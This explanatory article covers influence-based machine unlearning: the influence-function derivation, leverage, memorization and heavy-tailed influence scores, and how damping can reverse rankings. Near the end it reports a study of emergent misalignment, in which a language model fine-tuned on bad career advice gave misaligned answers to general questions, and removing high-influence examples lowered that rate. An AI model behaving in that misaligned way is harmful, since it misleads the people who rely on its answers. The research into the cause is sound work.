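# Unequal Influence of Training Points and Unstable Influence Estimates in Machine Unlearning

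## What does influence-based unlearning try to do?

Machine unlearning removes the effect of chosen training examples from a machine-learning model after training has ended. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them to make the average loss, a measure of prediction error, small over a collection of examples. If an organisation later deletes one of those examples from its database, the parameters don't change, so the model keeps whatever the example contributed. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. The most often cited motive is the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people request the deletion of their records. Developers may also want to remove wrong labels or data that make a model biased.

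Influence-based unlearning is a family of methods that use calculus to estimate what a model's parameters would have been without the examples to be forgotten, and then set the parameters to the estimated values. The estimate comes from the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to study how much a fitted model depends on single observations.

### The retrained model as the reference

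A deletion request splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples to remove, and a retain set, which holds everything else. In the formulation of *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026), which is typical of the field, the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. The obvious way to get one is to train again from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers judge every faster method by how closely its output matches this retrained model.

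Retraining is slow and expensive, and it would have to be repeated because people can ask for deletion at any time. Mercuri and colleagues noted in 2022 that a modern deep network could take several weeks and millions of dollars to train. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) sets three goals for unlearning, which are to remove the information completely, take less time than retraining, and keep the model about as useful as before. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) timed several approximate methods on ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their influence-based method took about 8% as long as retraining.

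Retraining on the same retain set gives a slightly different model each time, because training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the reference as a probability distribution over models. An unlearning method succeeds when the models it produces follow nearly the same distribution. Certified removal gives a proven bound on the difference between the two distributions. Most experiments only compare a few of the unlearned model's accuracies with those of a few retrained models.

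### Deriving the influence function

Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ when the parameters are $\theta$, and

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)$$

for the average over all $N$ training examples. Training returns the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize $R$. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, whose paper brought the method into wide use in machine learning, ask what happens to $\hat\theta$ when one example $z$ disappears. Deletion is an abrupt change, and calculus wants a gradual one, so they first change the weight of $z$ by a small amount $\epsilon$:

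$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient (the vector of slopes with respect to each parameter) is zero, whatever the value of $\epsilon$:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Now differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The first term gives the Hessian $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss, times the rate at which the optimum moves. The second term leaves the gradient of $z$. Rearranged, that is

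$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence function. In the average $R$ every example carries weight $1/N$, so deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/N$. Extending the straight line that far gives the estimated effect of removal on the parameters:

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

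Nobody has retrained anything at this point. The right-hand side needs only the existing model and the data.

In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026), Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues call the sign of this step "sometimes counterintuitive". At $\hat\theta$ the gradients of all $N$ examples sum to zero, so the gradient of $z$ is the opposite of the sum of the others. When $z$ is removed, the downhill direction for the remaining examples is therefore the uphill direction for $z$, so gradient ascent on the forget set, a popular shortcut, starts in a sensible direction. But it lacks the inverse Hessian, which turns the step towards the new minimum, by making it longer where the loss is flat and shorter where it is steep, and determines how far to go.

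As a small example, suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ fitted to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with half the squared distance as the loss. The minimum is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the point 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that deleting this point changes the mean by −6/5 = −1.2, to 2.8. The mean of the remaining four numbers is 2.5. The predicted change is in the right direction but 20% too small, because the Hessian still includes the deleted point's curvature. With a thousand data points, the shortfall would be 0.1%.

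### One formula, two uses

Adding the estimated change to the current parameters gives a deletion update, which is influence-based unlearning in its plainest form. The same expression also yields a score. To estimate how removing $z$ would change the loss on some test example, multiply the parameter change by the gradient of the test loss:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

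A positive score means that the test loss would rise without $z$, so $z$ was helpful for that prediction. A negative one marks a harmful point. Sorting the training set by this number ranks its members by their estimated importance. (Readers who go to the literature should watch the sign, since Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight, and their scores point the other way.)

Neither use requires writing out the Hessian, which has a hundred trillion entries for a network with ten million parameters. Koh and Liang use the fact that multiplying the Hessian by a single vector takes relatively little computation. An iterative solver can find $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ from a series of such products. Scoring each training example then takes only a dot product between this vector and the example's gradient. They checked the scores on logistic regression, a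 simple linear classifier, with 55,000 images of handwritten digits and 7,840 parameters. For the 500 training points with the largest scores, the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the changes after actual retraining.

Deletion requests usually concern more than one example. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, extend the derivation by taking a little weight from every member of a group at once. Because the formula is linear in the gradients, the estimate for a forget set $D_f$ is the sum of the estimates for its members:

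$$\hat\theta_{-D_f}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\sum_{z\in D_f}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The same holds for the estimated change in a test prediction or a test loss. It fails for the loss on the removed points themselves, because which losses are measured depends on which points are in the group. When a group contains both $a$ and $b$, the total includes the effect of removing $a$ on the loss of $b$ and the effect of removing $b$ on the loss of $a$. Neither point's estimate for itself contains those terms.

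Additivity means that a group's influence can be estimated by summing the estimates for its individual points, which takes little extra computation. But it assumes that the points are not redundant, which can be false. Koh, Ang and colleagues describe a cluster of similar points in which removing any one has little effect, but removing all of them has a large effect.

Implementations differ in details that affect the size of the step. Jia and colleagues rescale the weights so that the retained examples again sum to one, which replaces $1/N$ with one over the size of the retain set when the model is exactly at its minimum. For a forget set of 10%, this lengthens the step by about 11%. They report that the rescaling improved unlearning in practice. Wu and colleagues use the Hessian of the retain set alone in their theoretical version, which gives the exact answer, 2.5, in the example of the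 five numbers.

### What the derivation assumes

The reasoning above depends on three conditions. The parameters must be at a minimum of the training loss, so that the gradients sum to zero. The Hessian must have an inverse. And the change must be small enough for a linear approximation to track how the optimum moves, which is plausible for one example in 55,000 but much less so for a tenth of the data. Koh and Liang satisfy the first two conditions by assuming a strictly convex loss, which is shaped roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point. Regularized logistic regression meets that assumption.

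Neural networks do not meet the assumption that training reaches a unique minimum of the loss. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that practitioners often stop training before the minimum to save computation or avoid overfitting. They also note that a network with more parameters than examples has many minima, and which one it reaches depends on where it started. The Hessian can then have directions of zero curvature, which leave it without an inverse, or negative curvature, along which the inverse points the wrong way.

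The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of $H$ and inverts $H+\lambda I$. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the calculation then divides by $h+\lambda$ instead of $h$. This barely changes the step in steep directions, but with $\lambda=0.01$ it makes the step in a nearly flat direction with $h=0.001$ eleven times shorter. Bae and colleagues show that damping is the same as adding a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$, for moving away from the original parameters. Retraining from scratch has no such penalty, so damping changes the problem that the estimate solves as well as stabilizing the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues call the damped direction a "regularized surrogate" for the true displacement.

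Koh and Liang reported an encouraging early result for a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 steps and whose Hessian needed damping with $\lambda=0.01$. Across the 100 most influential points, predicted and actual changes in loss still correlated at 0.86. However, they measured the actual changes by continuing to train the existing model without each point, and these changes are easier to predict than those from retraining from scratch.

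### Deleting random examples and deleting a class

For most deletion requests, a model that has unlearned a set of photographs should classify them about as accurately as photographs it has never seen, so getting one wrong is not a sign that the model has unlearned it. Wu and colleagues give a short proof for the case where all training examples are independent draws from one population and the examples to delete are chosen at random. A model retrained without the forget set has never seen those examples, so they are equivalent to fresh test examples. Its expected accuracy on them is therefore its accuracy on the population.

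In experiments, retrained models are about as accurate on the forgotten data as on the test data. When Wu and colleagues removed 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the new models scored 94.75% on the forgotten images and 94.35% on the test set. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports 72% on both after random deletion of 10% of the data. Gradient ascent, by contrast, wrecked the classifier, reducing accuracy to 20.02% on the forgotten CIFAR-10 images and 20.39% on the test set. Jia and colleagues likewise note that a higher value on their error-based measure of forgetting is not necessarily better, and that the value should be close to the retrained model's.

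When the forget set is a whole class rather than a random sample, low accuracy on it is the right target, because a network trained without any pictures labelled "truck" has no examples from which to learn that label. *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn. The retrained models averaged 0.00% accuracy on the deleted class, down from 99.71% for the original model, while test accuracy was essentially unchanged at 94.41%. Class forgetting also seems easier than random deletion. In the experiments of *CoUn* (2025), even brief further training on the retain set brought a model close to the retrained one after the truck class was removed. *CoUn* explains that a separate class is less entangled with the remaining data. Good results on class forgetting may therefore be weak evidence that a method handles random deletion well.

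Accuracy is a poor measure of unlearning after random deletion, so researchers also use membership inference, which tests whether a given example was in a model's training data. The test relies on models' tendency to be more confident on examples from their training set. If unlearning has worked, the forgotten examples should look like examples that were never in the training set. In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, the test scored 50% on the retrained model after random deletion, the same as guessing. The target is again the retrained model's score, which depends on the design of the test and the kind of deletion.

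### Unlearning and untraining

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers should distinguish between two problems that are both called "unlearning". They propose the term "untraining" for reversing the effect of training on the specific examples in the forget set, with a model retrained on the retain set as the reference. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. The reference for this is a model trained without any instance of the concept, including instances outside the forget set.

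Their example is a dataset of simple shapes with many circles and few stars. The forget set contains two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the training data, but it misclassifies the star. After unlearning "being a circle or a star", it misclassifies every circle and star. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every instance of the concept, so forgetting a complete class hides the difference.

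A person's request to delete their data calls for untraining, while removing dangerous knowledge from a language model calls for unlearning. Membership inference is the wrong check in the second case, because a model may show no trace of the listed documents and still have the knowledge from others. Influence-based unlearning is, despite its name, a form of untraining, because its update sums only over the forget set and approximates the effect of leaving those examples out. Untraining also avoids a practical weakness that Triantafillou and colleagues concede in the proposed definition of unlearning, which refers to the full set of examples of a behaviour even though nobody can specify that set in many cases.

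On this view, how much the model should change depends on the examples being forgotten. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that when the forget set has little effect on predictions for its own examples or any others, perfect untraining leaves the model unchanged. When it strongly affects both, the model should lose accuracy on the forgotten examples and on some retained ones.

Fan and colleagues designed Influence-guided Machine Unlearning (IMU) to give more of the unlearning effort to points with higher estimated influence, because they consider the influence of forgotten points "highly non-uniform". A small subset may account for most of the model's fit to the forget set, while the rest add little or nothing new. Methods that treat all the points alike risk disturbing parameters that matter for the retained data. Drawing on a 2021 study by Basu, Pope and Feizi, Fan and colleagues also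 describe influence estimates in deep networks as "often brittle and unreliable", because the estimates frequently fail to predict what retraining does and their accuracy varies with the network's depth, width and regularization.

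## Why do some training points matter far more than others?

The unequal influence that Fan and colleagues describe in deep networks also appears in linear regression with five data points. Regression is a good place to start because a short formula gives the exact effect of removing any point, with no estimation error.

### The exact removal effect in linear regression

Suppose four data points lie at $x=1$, $y=1$ and a fifth lies far away at $x=4$, $y=8$. A line through the origin has one parameter, its slope $\theta$, and the slope with the smallest squared error is $\sum xy/\sum x^2=36/20=1.8$. This line predicts 1.8 for each near point and 7.2 for the far one. The residual, the label minus the prediction, is therefore −0.8 for each near point and 0.8 for the far one, so all five residuals are the same size.

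Removing only the far point lowers the slope from 1.8 to 1, a change of −0.8. Removing just one of the near points raises it from 1.8 to 35/19, or about 1.842, a change of about +0.042. The far point's effect is 19 times as large.

To see where the 19 comes from, write $S=\sum_j x_j^2$ and let $e_i$ be the residual of point $i$. Removing that point takes $x_iy_i$ out of the numerator of the slope and $x_i^2$ out of the denominator:

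$$\theta_{-i}-\theta=\frac{S\theta-x_iy_i}{S-x_i^2}-\theta=-\frac{x_ie_i}{S-x_i^2}=-\frac{1}{S}\cdot\frac{x_ie_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=\frac{x_i^2}{S}.$$

The number $h_i$ is the point's leverage. With half the squared error as the loss, $S$ is the curvature of the total loss and $x_i^2$ is the part of it that point $i$ supplies, so leverage is the point's own share of the curvature. With several parameters the formula keeps its form:

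$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta=-\frac{H^{-1}x_ie_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i.$$

Here $H$ is the sum of $x_jx_j^\top$ over the data. (It is a sum and not an average, so the factor $1/N$ from the influence function disappears.)

| | A near point | The far point |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leverage | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Slope after removal | 1.842 | 1 |
| Removal effect on the slope | +0.042 | −0.8 |
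| Squared error on the point, before removal | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Squared error on the point, after removal | 0.71 | 16 |

The residuals are equal in size, so they cancel out of the comparison. The far point's input is 4 times as large. Dividing by $1-h$ then multiplies its effect by 5, but a near point's by only 1.05, which makes the far point another 4.75 times as influential. The product is 19. (The influence function lacks the denominator, so it predicts a change of only −0.16 for the far point.)

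The fraction $e_i/(1-h_i)$ is the refitted model's error on the removed point. For the far point it equals 0.8/0.2 = 4, which matches the refitted line with slope 1, since that line predicts 4 where the label is 8. The ordinary residual is only 0.8 because the far point pulls the original line towards itself. So a point's effect depends both on its inputs and on how badly a model fitted to the other points predicts its label.

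A point needs both leverage and a residual to have any effect. If the far point had the label 4, all five points would lie on a line with slope 1. Removing the far point would then leave the fitted line unchanged, even though its leverage would still be 0.8.

Effects on the removed point's own loss are more unequal still. For squared error, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives the exact increase in a point's loss when it leaves the training set:

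$$e_i^2\left[\frac{2h_i}{1-h_i}+\frac{h_i^2}{(1-h_i)^2}\right].$$

This comes to 15.36 for the far point and 0.069 for a near one, a ratio of about 220. Membership inference tests for this kind of gap, so the far point is much easier to detect, even though the fitted line's error is the same size at all five points.

In linear regression, the leverages always add up to the number of parameters, which is 1 in the example (four times 0.05, plus 0.8). When there are many more training points than parameters, the average leverage is therefore small, and only a point with unusual inputs can have a large share of the total.

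### Classifiers and networks

Most classifiers have no exact formula of this kind, but influence still splits into a sensitivity and a residual. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) defines a matrix $J$ whose entry $J_{ij}$ is how much prediction $i$ changes per unit change in the label of training point $j$, after the model is refitted. In linear regression, $J_{jj}$ is the leverage of point $j$. The far point has a leverage of 0.8, so raising its label from 8 to 9 raises the line's prediction there by 0.8.

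They prove that the influence of point $j$ on prediction $i$, meaning the effect of giving the point a little more weight, is

$$\mathcal I_{ij}=J_{ij}\,r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the residual. The proof uses the chain rule. For squared error and for the logistic loss of a two-class classifier, the gradient of a point's loss is minus its residual times the gradient of the model's output at that point. The residual is just a number, so it comes out in front, and the remaining factors are the same ones that give the response to a label change. For classifiers with many classes there is one residual per class, and the influence is a sum of such products. The identity is exact wherever the gradient of the training loss is zero and the Hessian has an inverse. To first order, deleting a point has the same effect as moving its label onto the model's current prediction.

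In a classifier, the residual is the label minus the predicted probability. If a model gives one point's correct label a probability of 0.99 and another's 0.2, their residuals are 0.01 and 0.8. If both points had the same sensitivity, the badly fitted one would have 80 times the influence of the well fitted one.

Geertsema and Geertsema tested $J$ by changing labels and refitting small networks, starting from the trained parameters rather than from scratch. On three tabular datasets, the largest with a million training examples, $J$ predicted the resulting shifts almost perfectly ($R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.00). On a classifier trained on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, $R^2$ was 0.92. The trained digit classifier gave the typical training image a probability of about 0.92 for its true class, so any image it misclassified had a residual at least six times the typical size.

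The identity also implies that a point the model fits exactly has zero influence. This is a problem for deep networks, which fit nearly all of their training data. In the regression formula, if a point almost entirely determines its own prediction, its residual and $1-h$ are both near zero. The residual divided by $1-h$ is the error at that point when the model is fit to only the other data. This error can be large, so removing a point with a tiny residual can still have a large effect.

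*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) studies how the effect of removing a point varies across a training set. The analysis covers linear models with a convex loss, where the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples and the inputs are drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Cui measures each point's effect by the squared distance the parameters move when it is removed. As the dataset grows, the distribution of these effects settles into a fixed shape that Cui can calculate. In a simulation of logistic regression with 4,000 dimensions and 8,000 examples, most points had a low or moderate effect, and the number of points with stronger effects fell off quickly.

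For squared error with noisy labels, Cui's calculation, which is partly conjectural, gives a rescaled chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of the square of a normally distributed variable. The most influential tenth of the points then accounts for about 44% of the total squared movement. No point in such a dataset is an outlier or belongs to a rare group, so considerable inequality arises from ordinary random variation. The scale of the distribution is proportional to the test error, so models that predict better depend less on any single point.

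In logistic regression, training points have less effect on average the farther they are from the decision boundary, where the classifier gives the classes equal probability. But at any given distance, most points have little effect and a smaller group has a large effect, and the gap between the two groups widens farther from the boundary. The influential points are those the model misclassifies when it trains without them. Points far on the wrong side are rare but matter a great deal, much like the far point in the earlier regression.

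Cui found a qualitatively similar map when adding artificial training points to classifiers for handwritten digits and chest X-rays. These classifiers used features from a small neural network. The theory assumes that the model is linear and that all examples come from a single cloud of data, but real datasets contain many kinds of examples, some very rare.

### Rare examples have no substitutes

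Adding a second copy of the far point to the regression raises the slope slightly, to about 1.889. Removing one of the two copies returns it to 1.8. The point itself is the same, but its removal effect has shrunk ninefold, from −0.8 to −0.089, because the remaining copy acts as a substitute.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, builds a theory of deep learning on this kind of difference. It starts from a puzzle. Networks fit nearly all their training labels, including those of outliers and mislabelled examples, which seems useless for predicting anything else. Feldman defines the memorization score of example $i$ in a dataset $D$ as

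$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[f_{D}(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr[f_{D\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $f_D$ is a model trained on all of $D$, $f_{D\setminus i}$ is one trained without the example, and the probabilities are over training randomness. This is the removal effect on the example's own accuracy, with the sign reversed. A score near 1 means that the model gets the example right only if it has trained on it. An example whose label follows from the rest of the data scores near 0.

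Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail are rare, and a model may not predict well on a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it. In a dataset of $n$ examples, some subpopulations will have exactly one representative. Learning that example's label will help with future cases if the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of the population, but will barely help if it is far rarer. The learner can't tell from a single example how rare the subpopulation is, so to be as accurate as possible it has to memorize both kinds.

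Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on). About 17% of the examples will be the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that fails to fit them will have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. A mislabelled example from a common subpopulation is different, because its neighbours reveal the correct label and memorizing the wrong one can do harm.

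*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, reports that later work used information theory to reach a similar conclusion about lone examples, but that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, because leaving out each example in turn and retraining would have required millions of training runs. Any given example is in the training data of about 70% of the models. The difference in accuracy on that example between models trained with it and models trained without it estimates its memorization score, and the same models can be used for every example. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on a test image estimates the example's influence on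 that image. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

About 32% of ImageNet examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Chance cannot explain this, because with 2,000 models the standard error of a score is at most about 0.025, which puts 0.3 about twelve standard errors from zero. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. The high-scoring images were either unusual or ambiguous or mislabelled, and MNIST, which has little variety, contained few of them.

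Removing the 32% of ImageNet training images with high memorization scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, not much more than the 2.6 points lost by removing a random 32%. Many memorized images are mislabelled or odd in ways that never recur, so removing them doesn't lower test accuracy.

The effects on individual test images were far more concentrated. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised the accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images. For 774 of those images, only one training image had an effect of that size. They removed the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set, and retrained. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and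 the 888 images accounted for nearly all of that loss. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs and MNIST only 35.

In most pairs, the two images looked alike. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which reflects how people collected the datasets. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these showed visually similar objects from different sets of photographs.

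To save time, Feldman and Zhang also tried keeping the features of a fully trained network fixed and retraining only its last layer on each subset. Only 38 training images then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed features already placed memorized images close to others of their class, so most of the memorization had happened in earlier layers. A method that estimates influence from the last layer alone is likely to miss this memorization.

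### Testing substitution directly

If substitutes explain the inequality, adding near-copies of an example should reduce its influence. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. Of their 1,500 question-and-answer records, 1,000 were unique and the other 500 formed 100 groups of five. Each group contained an original and four copies with one token (a word or part of a word) of the answer replaced. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the model, each on a random half of the records, and compared the losses of models trained with and without each record.

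Including a unique record in training lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.495 for records with near-copies. A unique record's effect on itself was 9.1 times as large as the next largest effect on it. For a record with near-copies, this ratio was only 1.3, with the influence spread over the whole group.

However, the models reproduced the answers with near-copies about five times as accurately as the unique ones, on a standard measure of text overlap. A small removal effect therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned little from a record, because it may have learned the same thing from several others. Untraining one such record would leave its content in the model.

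This also happens without artificial copies. In 1,000 image classifiers trained on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, Meeus and colleagues found an image whose near-duplicate influenced it about as strongly as the image influenced itself (0.6681 and 0.6680).

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured the spread across much larger collections of text. For each of three datasets, they took about two million documents and trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. A document's score is how much training on it raises next-token accuracy on that document. In a collection of news articles, 85% of documents never scored above 0.2 during training, while a few scored above 0.6. Tables, lists, text in capitals and passages in several languages scored highest. Among the roughly 38,000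 articles with at least one near-duplicate, those with more duplicates tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39).

Scores were highest for documents of intermediate difficulty. The hardest documents scored low because even the models trained on them could not learn them.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a training document's memorization score, which measures its effect on the model's prediction of that same document, with its influence on other documents. Most validation documents were barely influenced by any single training document. A few were strongly influenced by one or several, and the strongest influences came from nearly identical texts. A training document generally needed a high memorization score to affect another document strongly, but a high score was not enough, and above 0.4 the largest effect on any validation document dropped sharply. Zhang and colleagues suggest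 that many of these high-scoring documents are low-quality text that the model can predict only by memorizing it and that doesn't help with anything else.

### Heavy tails in influence scores

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is impractical, so researchers have mostly studied estimates of influence in these models. In an early large-scale analysis, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied an approximate influence function to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For each prompt and answer in a set, they scored millions of training sequences by their estimated effect on the answer's probability. The highest scores usually followed a power law, under which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. For three of the answers, the fitted law was so heavy-tailed that its standard deviation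 was infinite. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer.

The individual effects were still small. For the eight answers whose tails Grosse and colleagues plotted, no sequence had an estimated influence above 1, which would correspond to multiplying the answer's probability by about 2.7. They concluded that the models had learned these answers from many sequences together.

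Some of this concentration could be noise. If the scores were pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution around zero, the top 1% of sequences would still hold about 7% of the positive total. The upper end of the reported range is far above that, but 12% is much closer. Real noise could also have heavier tails than a bell curve, for example if some documents have large gradients.

Noise can also make influence look less concentrated than it is, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that this affected their percentages. Many sequences may push an answer's probability up or down at random, with effects that largely cancel. Counting only the positive scores would keep half of this noise in the total and make the top sequences look less important. On the other hand, some of the top sequences seemed irrelevant to the answer, and nearly all of their estimated influence came from a handful of tokens.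 The researchers filtered out the most extreme cases and left open whether these were errors of the method or real effects.

Scores that measure a point's effect on its own loss also have heavy tails for a systematic reason, which *TAKE* (2026), a paper on condensing text datasets, calls "hard-sample bias". By the end of training, clean examples have gradients close to zero, so noisy or difficult examples dominate the scores. The regression formulas suggest how strong this bias can be. They square the residual when estimating this effect, so a residual ten times as large gives a score a hundred times as large. These scores may be accurate about the points' own losses, but they would still be a poor guide to which examples the model relies on for other predictions.

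### What retraining confirms

Spread measured by retraining is stronger evidence, because it compares models trained with and without the data and doesn't rely on a formula that could fail. However, Zhang and colleagues note that two models whose training data differ by one document also differ because of randomness in training, which obscures the document's effect. Averaging over many models solves this problem. When they ranked documents using separate sets of models, the rankings from small sets disagreed, but those from sets of 96 models already agreed closely. Feldman and Zhang split their CIFAR-100 runs into two halves of 2,000 models each. The halves yielded 1,095 and 1,062 high-influence pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other.

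Computing influence scores once and then retraining without a whole group of high-scoring examples takes less computation. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* for induction heads, components of a language model that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. They used Pythia models, whose training data is public, in four sizes from 14 to 160 million parameters. The scores again followed a power law, and the top 10% of the positively scored samples contributed up to 50% of the total, compared with about 26% for bell-shaped noise. High scorers were often repetitive text such as XML or LaTeX code.

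Skipping the top-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads as they emerged. Skipping the same number of random samples had a negligible effect, so the ranking had found samples that matter more. But the heads eventually reached a similar strength in either case, and they still developed to some extent when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the samples. The top-scoring samples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed, since the model can learn the same skill, more slowly, from the rest of the corpus. A heavy tail in the scores can therefore overstate how much the finished model depends on the top samples, even when retraining confirms that their influence is unusually large.

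In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, an end result of training in which a language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterwards, another model rated about 45% of its answers to a set of general questions as misaligned. The researchers then scored every example by its estimated contribution, removed some of the data and retrained 12 times for each selection to average out training randomness.

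Every example was bad advice, but some affected the misalignment rate more than others. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the rate, while removing the 20% with the highest scores lowered it to about 40% and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The results hardly changed when some of the remaining data was repeated to keep the number of training steps the same.

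To find out whether only the extremes mattered, Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by score into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. The misalignment rate rose with the score across most of the range, though not at every step. Compared with training on a random tenth of the examples, the lowest group gave a rate about 20 percentage points lower and the highest group about 20 points higher. Influence in this dataset seems to vary gradually rather than being concentrated in a few decisive examples. Because each group contained hundreds of examples, these tests support the ranking as a whole but provide little evidence about the score of any single example.

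Paulo and colleagues could not fully explain what the influential examples had in common. Advice that was overconfident or clearly wrong tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence. A classifier of harmful content also did less well than influence, and removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

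The ranking also depended on the model. For bad advice about cars, the scores from most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Scores from different runs of the same model had higher correlations, between 0.75 and 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data using other models' scores, the difference in effect between removing the most and the least influential examples was usually smaller than when they used OLMo's own scores.

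## Why do influence estimates miss what retraining would do?

An influence estimate divides a training point's gradient by the curvature of the loss, one direction of parameter space at a time. In deep networks, the loss is almost flat in many of these directions. Dividing by a curvature close to zero magnifies the gradient's component in that direction, including any errors, so a small and uncertain part of the calculation can determine the result.

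Some of this flatness comes from the networks' design. Many contain ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves every prediction the same. The loss is constant along the path these changes trace, so at a minimum of the loss, the curvature in that direction is zero.

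### How damping can reverse a ranking

Suppose two training points each have a gradient along a single direction. Point A has gradient 0.5 where the curvature is 1, and point B has gradient 0.01 where the curvature is 0.000001. Leaving aside the factor $1/N$, the estimated effect of removing a point on its own loss is

$$\frac{g^2}{h+\lambda},$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $h$ the curvature and $\lambda$ the damping.

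| Damping | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.25 | 9.1 |
| None | 0.25 | 100 |

A is more influential than B with the first setting, but B is 36 times as influential as A with the second, even though the model and the data are the same. The order flips at a damping of about 0.0004.

A deletion update is just as sensitive to the damping. Its step is proportional to $g/(h+\lambda)$, which for A is about 0.5 at either damping value. For B it is 10 with the larger damping and 909 with the smaller, so the update moves the model about 90 times as far with the smaller damping.

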